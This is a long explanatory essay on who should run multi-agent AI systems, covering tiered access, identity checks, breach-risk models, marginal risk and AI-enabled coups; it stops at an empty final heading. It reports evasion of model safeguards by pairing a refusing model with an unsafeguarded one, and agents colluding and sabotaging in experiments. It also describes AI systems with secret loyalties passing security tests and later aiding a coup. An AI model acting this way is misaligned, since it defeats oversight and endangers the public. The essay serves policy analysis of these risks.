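# Who should have access to multi-agent AI systems: misuse risks, tiered access and identity checks

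## What multi-agent AI systems are and how access to them is controlled

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and share their results. Programmers use such systems to write and check code, and in 2026 AI companies used very large ones to settle famous problems in mathematics. These systems could also help someone plan a cyberattack or a mass fraud. Anyone with a paid subscription can now run a small multi-agent system, and people with enough hardware can run one without any company supervising it.

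People disagree about who should be able to run multi-agent AI systems. Some fear that wide availability lets too many operators (whoever starts a system and gives it its goal) cause large-scale harm. Others fear what a few companies or governments might do if they alone could run the strongest systems. Much of the practical work goes into partial restrictions. Tiered access gives different classes of user different capabilities or safeguards. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, and sometimes what they want the system for. Technical limits constrain what the agents can do, whoever runs them. Whether these restrictions help depends on what an operator needs and who can refuse to supply it.

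### One task, many agents

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, toward a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A chatbot that answers a question once has no such loop. The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the agent framework, turns that text into actions such as opening a file or running a test, returns the outcome to the model, gives it memory and lets it run other agents.

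Suppose a programmer wants to check a large codebase for errors. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how several agents can share this work in Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic. The programmer gives the request to one agent, the orchestrator, which splits the job and writes a brief for each part. One agent looks for security holes, another for slow code, and a third for places that the tests miss. The framework starts each one as a separate instance of the model with its own context window, the text a model can take in at once. A shared list records which parts are waiting, in progress or done, and an agent that finishes early claims another part. The agents can also message each other, so the security agent can message the testing agent to check whether any test runs a suspicious function. The orchestrator then merges the findings into one list for the programmer.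 *Building effective human-agent teams* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends adding an agent whose only job is to check the others' work.

Splitting a job among several agents helps because models get worse as their context fills up. Osmani gives the example of a single agent that gets perhaps 60% of the way through a complex change before details from one step blur into another. An agent with a narrow task has less material to mix up. However, every agent uses its own tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill. Agents that edit the same file can also overwrite each other's work, so a team is better suited to searching for errors than to fixing them all at once.

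In a simpler form of orchestration, "subagents" report back to the agent that launched them and cannot communicate with each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* suggests another form for codebase audits, in which the model writes a script that launches and directs the agents.

### What the public can run, and what providers run themselves

Anthropic added agent teams to Claude Code in February 2026. They are experimental and off by default, but users can turn them on with one line in a settings file. Each team has one lead, and its members cannot start their own teams. Osmani describes this limit as a deliberate guard against runaway costs and loss of human oversight. The scripted workflows come with every paid plan and are also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services.

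Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, went further and trained a model for the orchestrator's job. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), introduced a system called Agent Swarm, and a new version in April raised the limits to 300 subagents and about 4,000 steps per task. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the company left the subagents unchanged and trained only the orchestrator, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. If Moonshot had rewarded only the final result, the orchestrator could easily have failed by handing everything to one subagent or creating pointless subtasks, so the company also rewarded running work in parallel and subtasks that the subagents completed. Moonshot's own figures show a speedup of about 4.5 times over a single agent on tasks that divide well.

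The Kimi models have open weights. Moonshot publishes their parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them and nobody can withdraw them. The newest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available as a hosted service in late October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the publication of its 2.8 trillion parameters on November 5. The model is close to the best commercial models on many tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it ranked fourth overall in the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot offers Agent Swarm itself, which runs on the earlier Kimi K3, to paying members. People who run the weights on their own machines also need a framework.

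Free frameworks such as OpenClaw and Hermes can pursue open-ended requests with considerable autonomy, and an individual can run one at home without an organization's approval. Reid and colleagues conclude that "anyone can deploy agents". Fewer people deploy coordinated agents. When the same team consulted companies in mid-2026, it found that firms had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except mainly in coding. The team consulted only a selection of firms, and the market is changing quickly, but the findings suggest that use lags behind availability.

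Providers run agents on a much larger scale. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) supports the figures of 10,000 agents and 88 hours given in news accounts, but 10,000 agents did not work on the problem for the full 88 hours. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. The 88 hours began when OpenAI launched its first agents, which worked on several problems. Staff moved agents over to Navier–Stokes only after a smaller group of nearly 100 had settled a related question in about 50 hours. Staff also swapped in a better-trained version of the model and passed the best ideas from group to group, so people did part of the orchestration. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7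 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output.

Many companies and most governments could have paid for OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, but they could not have bought access to the model it used, which OpenAI had not released and called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its best model on sale at the time. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million at that price, or $1.3 million at Kimi K3.1 Pro's hosted price of $10 per million output tokens, not counting the charge for input.

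Such exclusive access can be short-lived. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running on an early version of the model reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic put the model on general sale the day the account appeared.

### What an operator needs, and who can refuse it

Running a multi-agent system takes a model, a framework, computing power, and tools or accounts through which the agents can act.

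A provider has strong control over a model under hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's computers and the provider can watch, limit or end its use. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after launching them in June 2026, and later restored it. Moonshot cannot do this for the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have downloaded. It can attach licence terms, but the licence for its earlier K2 model required only that very large businesses display the model's name.

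Withholding a multi-agent framework does little to restrict access. Free frameworks are already installed on many machines. Before Anthropic released agent teams, developers had found the unfinished feature in Claude Code and were building substitutes from subagents and short scripts.

Limits on computing power are harder to get around. The weights of Kimi K3 alone fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far more than the memory of a personal computer. An operator has to own a cluster of AI chips, rent one, or pay a company that hosts the open model, and any of those suppliers can refuse. Governments can also put pressure on suppliers. In November 2026, TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under American pressure. But Huawei has announced that its own chips can run K3.1 Pro, so a refusal by American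 firms does not necessarily prevent an operator from running that model. Such pressure also works best against very large buyers, because someone who wants a few dozen agents can rent what they need from many sellers and look like an ordinary customer to each of them.

Banks, email services, websites and the owners of code repositories control agents' access to tools and accounts. In the codebase example, the owner can let the agents read files but not change them. This kind of control is spread across more parties than any other, and those parties often cannot tell what they are dealing with. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents already use companies' customer services, and on the open internet no authority vouches for whoever is behind an agent.

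### Degrees of access

Of these four, a hosted model is the best place to control access, and most access policy starts there. Debate had mostly been about whether developers should publish their models and code until Toby Shevlane proposed an alternative in *Structured Access* (2022), which was to let people use a system through a cloud service without giving them a copy. The developer can then forbid some uses while allowing others, and the user cannot remove the restrictions by modifying the model. Providers have since built several levels of access on this idea, which does not cover open weights.

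| Degree of access | Who can use the model | What the provider can do afterwards | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The provider's own staff | Anything | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model, at its announcement |
| Selected partners | Organisations the provider picks | Watch, limit or end use | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Verified users | Organisations that apply and pass a check | Watch, limit or end use | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
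| General release with safeguards | Any customer | Watch, limit or end use; block risky requests | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing to copies already downloaded | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The same model can be offered at more than one degree of access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations doing protective or medical work can apply for Mythos through an access program, which gives verified users capabilities or reduced safeguards that others do not get. The safeguards rely on safeguard classifiers, separate models that detect risky kinds of request and block or reroute them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, an earlier version, its classifiers passed such requests to a weaker model, which happened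 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would also catch some harmless requests. This is hard to avoid with dual-use abilities, which can serve both protection and harm, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same software flaw in the same words and can be told apart only by knowing who they are.

Models also move down the table as access to them widens. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders in April 2026, and by June it was selling a model of that class, with classifiers, to the general public. The time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability is the adaptation period, when others can prepare defences. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks after the model's hosted launch.

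A developer that releases open weights has to take its precautions before publication. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Considerable ability evidently remained, since the hosted K3.1 Pro scored 64% on an index of security tasks, against 41% for Kimi K3, according to Artificial Analysis figures cited by Franzen. How much that matters depends on the marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

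The table leaves out how many agents each customer can run. A provider can offer two customers the same model but let one run ten agents and the other a thousand. For multi-agent systems, the number of agents may matter as much as which model a customer gets, and a provider can enforce a limit on it only while hosting the model.

### Misuse and accidents

Identity checks and access programs mainly address misuse, in which an operator intends harm, but groups of agents can also cause harm that no operator intended. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and warned that quirks harmless in one agent might compound across many. Reid and colleagues add that agents started from the same specification share its flaws, so a single mistake can repeat across the whole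 group faster than a person can intervene.

Harm can have an ordinary cause, as the codebase check shows. In Claude Code, every member of a team starts with the lead's permissions. If a programmer gets tired of approving each action and switches off the prompts for the lead, they are off for the whole team, and any member can then run a misjudged command. This programmer would pass a KYC check immediately. Read-only access to the files would limit the damage, both here and when the operator is malicious.

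## Arguments that wide access raises the risk

A service that anyone can join will have more malicious users than one that admits only a few. With coordinated agents, each of those users can do work that once took several skilled people, and can attack hundreds of targets at once. If the model has open weights, nobody can recall it once the harm becomes clear. Each step in this basic case for restricting access is plausible, but any estimate of the total risk depends heavily on a couple of guesses.

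### A simple model of breaches

Suppose that malicious users of an AI service set agents to break into websites. The number of breaches to expect is:

expected breaches = users × malicious share × share not blocked × targets per attacker × success rate

The "share not blocked" is the fraction of malicious users who get past the provider's safeguards. The table applies the formula to an open service with safeguards and an access program that vets its users and gives them the same system without safeguards.

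| Input | Open service | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 5,000 |
| Malicious share | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share not blocked | 5% | 100% |
| Targets per attacker | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Success rate | 8% | 8% |
| **Expected breaches** | **4,800** | **48** |

On the open service, 1,000 users are malicious and 50 of them get past the safeguards. Each of the 50 attacks 1,200 sites and breaches 96, for a total of 4,800 breaches. The access program would admit an average of 0.5 malicious users, which gives an expected 48 breaches. It has about a 61% chance of admitting no attackers, and if it admitted one, that person would breach 96 sites. To keep expected breaches on the open service to 48, its safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 2,000 malicious users (0.05%).

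These inputs are illustrative. The number of targets and the success rate are rounded from a real campaign in autumn 2026, in which one operator's agents tried more than 1,200 websites and breached those of over 100 companies, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026). The other inputs are assumptions. The vetted group has the higher malicious share because a system without safeguards will attract people who want to misuse it, and some of them may pass the check.

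The two inputs supported by some evidence don't affect the comparison, because they are the same for both services. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reported that other attackers using Cairn, the same free hacking framework, got into 10 of at least 19 targets. If those attackers were counted as one, the totals would fall to 500 breaches for the open service and 5 for the other, which is still a hundred times as many for the open service.

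The result depends on how many attackers get through, and that number rests on guesses. If only 1 in 10 million users of the open service were malicious, it would have 10 malicious users, an average of 0.5 would get past the safeguards, and the service would do no worse than the access program. A hundredfold overestimate of the malicious share is quite possible, and correcting it would eliminate the difference between the two.

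The share not blocked is a share of attackers, while a safeguard classifier blocks individual requests, so the share can be much higher than the classifier's miss rate. If a classifier stopped 95% of harmful requests and each try were independent, more than half of attackers would get one through within 14 tries. A provider can counter this by suspending accounts after a few refusals. But attackers can also tell each other what works, so the share not blocked could rise suddenly and stay high until the provider fixes the problem.

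### Means and motive

The formula is probably too simple, because it treats malicious users as a fixed share, so that ten times as many users bring ten times as many attackers. Someone who wants to break into websites has more reason than most people to seek out a system that can do it. Attackers may therefore be among the first to sign up, and later growth may bring mostly harmless users. A sceptic can also argue that wide access matters little, because most people are able to do serious harm but don't want to.

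In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, written before AI agents existed in their present form, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Hardly anyone would want to destroy a city, but some people would do it out of hatred or delusion, for extortion, or just to see what happened. The world has enough people that hundreds of them might each destroy one. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it the "apocalyptic residual". They can do little while destruction remains difficult, so spreading the means to do it is dangerous because it makes destruction easy for them too.

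Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world gets far better at preventive policing or global governance. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

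A technology could have this effect by making moderate harm extremely easy, as in the bomb example. It could also do so by making extreme harm only moderately easy, as with a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. In the second case, the number of breaches is a poor measure of the risk, because one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each attacker who gets past the safeguards has a 1% chance of causing one. The 50 attackers on the open service would then have about a 39% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, compared with about 0.5% for the access program.

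Some historical evidence supports the idea that motive can exist without means. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But two groups are too few to estimate how common such people are, and the model requires a number for this.

Ordinary crime is motivated by money, which is not an unusual motive. If agents make attacks cheaper, victims who were not worth robbing become worth it, and more people may be tempted to try. Better tools would then increase the share of users who are malicious, which weakens the sceptic's objection for hacking and fraud.

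Bostrom's argument does not always favour restriction, though. Some scenarios in the same paper involve a few powerful states with strong incentives to strike first, and restricting public access to a technology would do nothing to prevent such a strike.

### Agents in place of accomplices

Difficult crimes often need several people, which is itself a protection. Bostrom compares a bomb that is easy to build with one that takes five semi-skilled people a year, and thinks most cities would probably survive in the second case. If one person with a group of agents could do the work of all five, that protection would disappear.

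Recruiting accomplices is hard because skilled people are scarce and any of them might report the plot. If a plotter needs four recruits and each has a 20% chance of going to the police, the plot has only a 41% chance of going unreported, even if nobody makes a mistake. Agents don't need to be persuaded or given a share of the money. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that an agent can be an effective attacker without being an expert hacker. Human hacking teams are also limited to coordinating at human speed. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect groups of agents to escape this limit, dividing up tasks and changing strategy as they go.

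The argument is strongest for crimes that people can commit entirely on computers. Agents can write code and messages, but they cannot handle uranium or grow a pathogen, so a plot that involves physical work still needs people, materials and somewhere to work. Bostrom suggests controls on these, such as checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Such controls would still be of some use even if agents supplied all the expertise.

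Someone who uses an agent on a hosted service to plan a crime also risks being caught, because the provider can read their requests. They can avoid this particular risk by running an open-weights model on their own machines.

Operators can also combine the two kinds of access. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), who paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model whose safeguards they had disabled. On a task that involved producing vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The problem remains, because a provider sees only the part of the job that reaches its own model. For multi-agent systems, assuming that only 5% goes unblocked may therefore be optimistic, even if the classifier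 works well on whole requests.

### Many targets at once

An operator can start another agent for each new target, so one person can attack many targets at once. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that automating what people can already do, at much larger scale and speed, could produce results beyond what people achieve. The price is not much of an obstacle. The campaign against 1,200 websites cost about $5,000, or roughly $4 per site, based on an estimate in Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026).

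More attempts do not always mean more breaches, however. The formula uses an 8% success rate however many people attack, but 50 attackers who look for the same weaknesses will often find the same sites, and defenders can use agents too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending, changes when both sides put in more effort.

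In their model of hacking, a system contains N software flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it. The expected number of useful flaws is:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If an attacker and a defender each find 10 of a system's 100 flaws, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's ten, leaving nine that the attacker can use. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 usable flaws. That number falls back to nine when each side finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. Equal growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line and a large enough one can cover the whole front.

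The model suggests that giving everyone better agents could make things worse before making them better. It does not show where today's software is on this curve. The basic version also assumes that no new flaws appear and that a flaw stops being useful as soon as the defender finds it. But programmers keep adding flaws, and a small online shop may take months to install a fix, or never install it. These differences favour the attacker. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender gains when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely if both are running the same AI model. In the extreme case where equal effort turns up identical flaws, the attacker would have none to use.

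The evidence is mixed on whether agents help attackers or defenders more. Attackers need only one serious flaw, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that most attacks take several steps, each of which is a chance to detect them. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared attacking and defending agents in live hacking contests and found no statistically significant difference once the defenders also had to keep their systems running. This is evidence that attackers don't inevitably have the advantage, but many real websites have no defending agent.

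Some kinds of attack may never reach the stage where growth on both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a ship. Every interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them, so the number of hits keeps rising as both sides fire more. Fraud may be closer to this than to hacking, because nobody can find and fix every way a message might fool someone. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks based on deception for future work.

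### What nobody can recall

In the breach model, publishing a model's weights permanently raises the share not blocked to 100%, because no provider can restrict the copies. With the other inputs unchanged, the open service's 1,000 malicious users would cause 96,000 breaches. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that all of them have the hardware to run the model and that the published model is as capable as the hosted one. Still, a provider can loosen restrictions that prove too tight, but it cannot reverse a decision to publish the weights.

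Capabilities would spread even if nobody published a model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to the falling cost of training. Chips give more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computation to reach the same performance. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

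Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. The performance effect increases what a given budget can achieve, so the biggest spenders move further ahead. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at a few large developers and reach everyone else later. If so, restricting access gives people time to adapt but does not permanently prevent the capability from spreading.

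The leaders' better models can help protect everyone else during that time, for example by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues expect this protection to weaken when performance approaches a ceiling and the followers catch up. It may also fail in fields that favour the attacker. For example, a very capable protein-prediction model might still not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

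The paper deals with the cost of training, which a person who downloads a finished model doesn't pay. The largest open models are still too expensive for some casual attackers to run, but fewer will be priced out as chips get cheaper.

A harder objection to answer is that attackers already have tools. The comparison between 4,800 breaches and 48 assumes that everyone who fails the vetting gives up. Suppose instead that all 1,000 malicious users can fall back on a free model that succeeds against 4% of targets. They would cause 48,000 breaches even if the better service turned them all away. Opening that service with its safeguards would let 50 of them double their success rate, adding 2,400 breaches, or 5%. This increase is the marginal risk, and it shrinks as free models improve. In August 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* described the gap between open and closed models on hacking tasks as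 "real but narrowing". The case for restricting a model is therefore strongest while it can do something that no freely available model can, and much weaker once one catches up.

### Harm without malicious users

Wide access could also cause harm that nobody intended. When many people run agents independently, their agents will trade, negotiate and exchange information with strangers' agents. Ten systems can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 can form almost 500,000, far too many for anyone to test in advance. Shah and colleagues call the resulting dangers structural risks, meaning harms that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would have prevented.

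Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, those with different goals can end up in conflict, and those that are supposed to compete can collude, for example to keep prices high. Small errors can also build up until the result is unreliable, even when no single error is serious. In one of the team's own experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions that could be answered correctly from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a newer model would presumably lose less information.

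The best real example comes from much simpler programs, the automated traders involved in the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010. The market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while these programs reacted to each other's trades. Later studies concluded that they did not start the crash, but Hammond and colleagues report wide agreement that they contributed to it. The crash happened too fast for people to follow, and a temporary halt in trading gave the market a chance to recover.

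No single body can stop every agent on the open internet the way a stock exchange can halt trading. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who sets the rules: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. Many controls that work in the first setting are unavailable in the last. For example, agents at dozens of unconnected companies might all use the same free online tool. If someone tampered with it, false instructions could reach all of them within hours, and each company could disconnect only its own agents.

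It can also be hard to tell how many people control a large group of agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. One operator with many agents can pose as many independent customers or reviewers. Even when an identity check cannot predict who will misuse a system, it could help if it ties each agent to a person and lets others see which agents belong to the same person.

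These dangers are less well established than hacking. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025, when groups of advanced agents were still rare, and much of their evidence comes from small experiments and older technology. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen large-scale cases of agents taking over the shared infrastructure they depend on.

It is also unclear whether restricting access would solve the problem. Fewer operators would mean fewer unplanned encounters, and a provider that hosts most of the agents could stop them quickly. But Hammond and colleagues also warn that if a small number of similar models run most of the world's agents, those agents could all fail together. Limiting the public to two or three companies' models would make this more likely. How many people may run agents and how many different models they run are separate choices. A policy that reduces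 unplanned encounters by cutting the number of operators could increase the risk of agents failing together if it also cuts the number of models.

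## Arguments that concentrated control raises the risk

Critics of restricted access think the dangers it creates can outweigh the ones it prevents. A provider that admits only a few users turns away defenders as well as attackers. It also leaves the strongest systems with a small number of people, who might misuse them, let them be stolen or use them to favour some businesses over others.

### Defenders without tools

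The breach model in the previous section did not include defenders. A website's owner can use agents to search her own code for flaws and fix them before an attacker exploits them. Suppose that wide access enables enough owners to do this that the attackers' success rate halves, from 8% to 4%. The open service would then lead to 2,400 expected breaches instead of 4,800. The access program leads to only 48, so on these numbers better defence is not nearly enough to offset the harm from the 50 attackers who get past the open service's safeguards.

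It can make up for them only if many attackers would be active anyway. The table below adds attackers who fall back on a free model that succeeds against 4% of targets. Wide defensive use halves that rate too.

| Malicious users with a free fallback (out of 1,000) | Vetted users only | Open service, no help to defenders | Open service, success rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
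| 100 | 4,848 | 9,360 | 4,680 |
| All 1,000 | 48,048 | 50,400 | 25,200 |

If opening the service would otherwise less than double the number of breaches, halving the success rate would leave fewer breaches than keeping the service closed. Here that condition is met once about 93 of the 1,000 malicious users have a fallback. If all of them have one, a 5% cut in success rates would be enough to offset the effect of opening the service.

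Good free models do seem to arrive quickly. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking. But the halved success rate is only an assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems first. They cite Google, which found flaws that older methods missed after it added language models to its fuzzers, tools that feed a program odd inputs to expose flaws. They give no figure for how many break-ins this prevents.

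Security professionals objected in June 2026 after an American government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) describes an open letter in which 54 of them asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that other models, some of them Chinese, could already find insecure code just as well, and that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous. In SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the head of one security company added that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

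The letter's two claims are hard to reconcile. If other models are as good as Anthropic's, defenders can switch to them and lose little. If Anthropic's are much better, attackers who use other models are at a disadvantage. Both claims could still hold if small differences in quality matter more to defenders, who have to find every serious flaw, than to attackers, who need only one.

Supporters of restriction can answer that an access program also includes defenders. If its members include the companies that write the most widely used software, their fixes protect people who never use the model. Suppose those members alone could cut attackers' success rates by 40%. With 100 fallback attackers, the access program would then lead to about 2,900 breaches and the open service to 4,680. With 1,000, the open service would still do better, but not by much, with 25,200 breaches compared with about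 28,800. So the case for wide access rests on the extra protection that excluded defenders would provide. This protection is probably greatest for software that nobody else checks, such as a small company's own website.

### Measuring the added risk

The fallback column is a crude way to represent marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a fuller method for judging what publishing a model's weights adds. They tried it on the automated search for software flaws:

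1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it could be anyone from a lone hacker to a state.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models. Attackers had used automated tools for years.
3. List the existing defences. Companies layer their security so that one flaw does not expose everything, and many pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The team knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used one to automate this search.
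5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. Defenders could use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. The team assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. They reached a very different conclusion when they applied the same steps to sexual images altered without the subject's consent. Open image models let non-experts make pictures of a specific person, some of the models ran on a phone, and people had already used them to do serious harm. The team also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six studies were not enough on their own to show that open models had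 increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

The conclusion about hacking is partly out of date. The fourth step relied on there being no known cases, but by autumn 2026 one operator's agents had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies. Such a case is evidence against open weights only if the attacker used an open model and would have had less success without it. The use of a free framework doesn't show this, because free frameworks can often run on hosted models.

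Agents also make it harder to assess risk one task at a time. Kapoor and colleagues assessed the task of finding software flaws and noted that writing malware would need a separate analysis. An agent can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and move on to the next target. A system that does all of this replaces a skilled person, even if each task might add little risk when assessed separately.

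Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped write the framework, have since become less confident about the sixth step. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the same institute, they write that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance", and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. Defenders may still have better tools than attackers, but partly because providers restrict their strongest models. This weakens arguments against restriction that rely on the 2024 result.

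Human uplift trials could improve the measurement of risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these trials, in which one group attempts a task with a model and a control group attempts it without. To measure how much risk a new agent system adds, a trial would have to give the control group the best system already available, since comparison with a group that had only a search engine would make almost any release look dangerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying the model.

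Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but even with better trials it would miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. Suppose that attackers succeed 8% of the time, and that five successive open models each raise that rate by a tenth. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but the rate will have risen to almost 13%. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that their framework is not a complete basis for release decisions, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

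### Seizing power without followers

A different worry is that the people who control the strongest systems will misuse them. Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and both can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union and failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

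Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from leaders needing people to carry out their orders. Their argument depends on AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials, which today's systems cannot. Once they can, a head of state could replace staff with systems loyal to one person. Each replacement would remove someone who might have refused an order or told the public about it. The remaining restraint would be the AI's refusal to follow unlawful orders, which the people who train it could remove.

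The head of an AI company might not need a position in government to seize power. Davidson and colleagues describe systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later help their developer stage a coup. They also consider leaders who use exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power gradually until a coup becomes possible.

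A rough calculation shows that a coup is less likely to be refused or exposed if it needs fewer people. If it needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or raising the alarm, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to five, the chance rises to about 77%. Real officers watch each other and tend to join or desert together, so 0.6% is probably too low. Agents are useful to criminals for the same reason, as the previous section explained, but a criminal on a hosted service faces the provider's safeguards. The provider's own leaders can switch those off and can also run far more agents than any customer.

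Wide public access would be a weak remedy, however. Running ten thousand agents takes a great many chips, so a citizen with a downloaded model could run far fewer than a company or government that owns data centres. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies adopt rules against misuse by their own staff, let auditors check their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several other parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier. These measures don't require publishing model weights or giving the public access.

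The argument counts heavily against giving one organisation a monopoly, and some firm supporters of restriction agree. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state with sole control of AI far beyond human ability could create an "unshakable totalitarian regime". They expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems likely to achieve such control. Foreign sabotage might deter a bid for world domination, but it offers less protection to people whose own government uses AI against them.

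### When one provider fails

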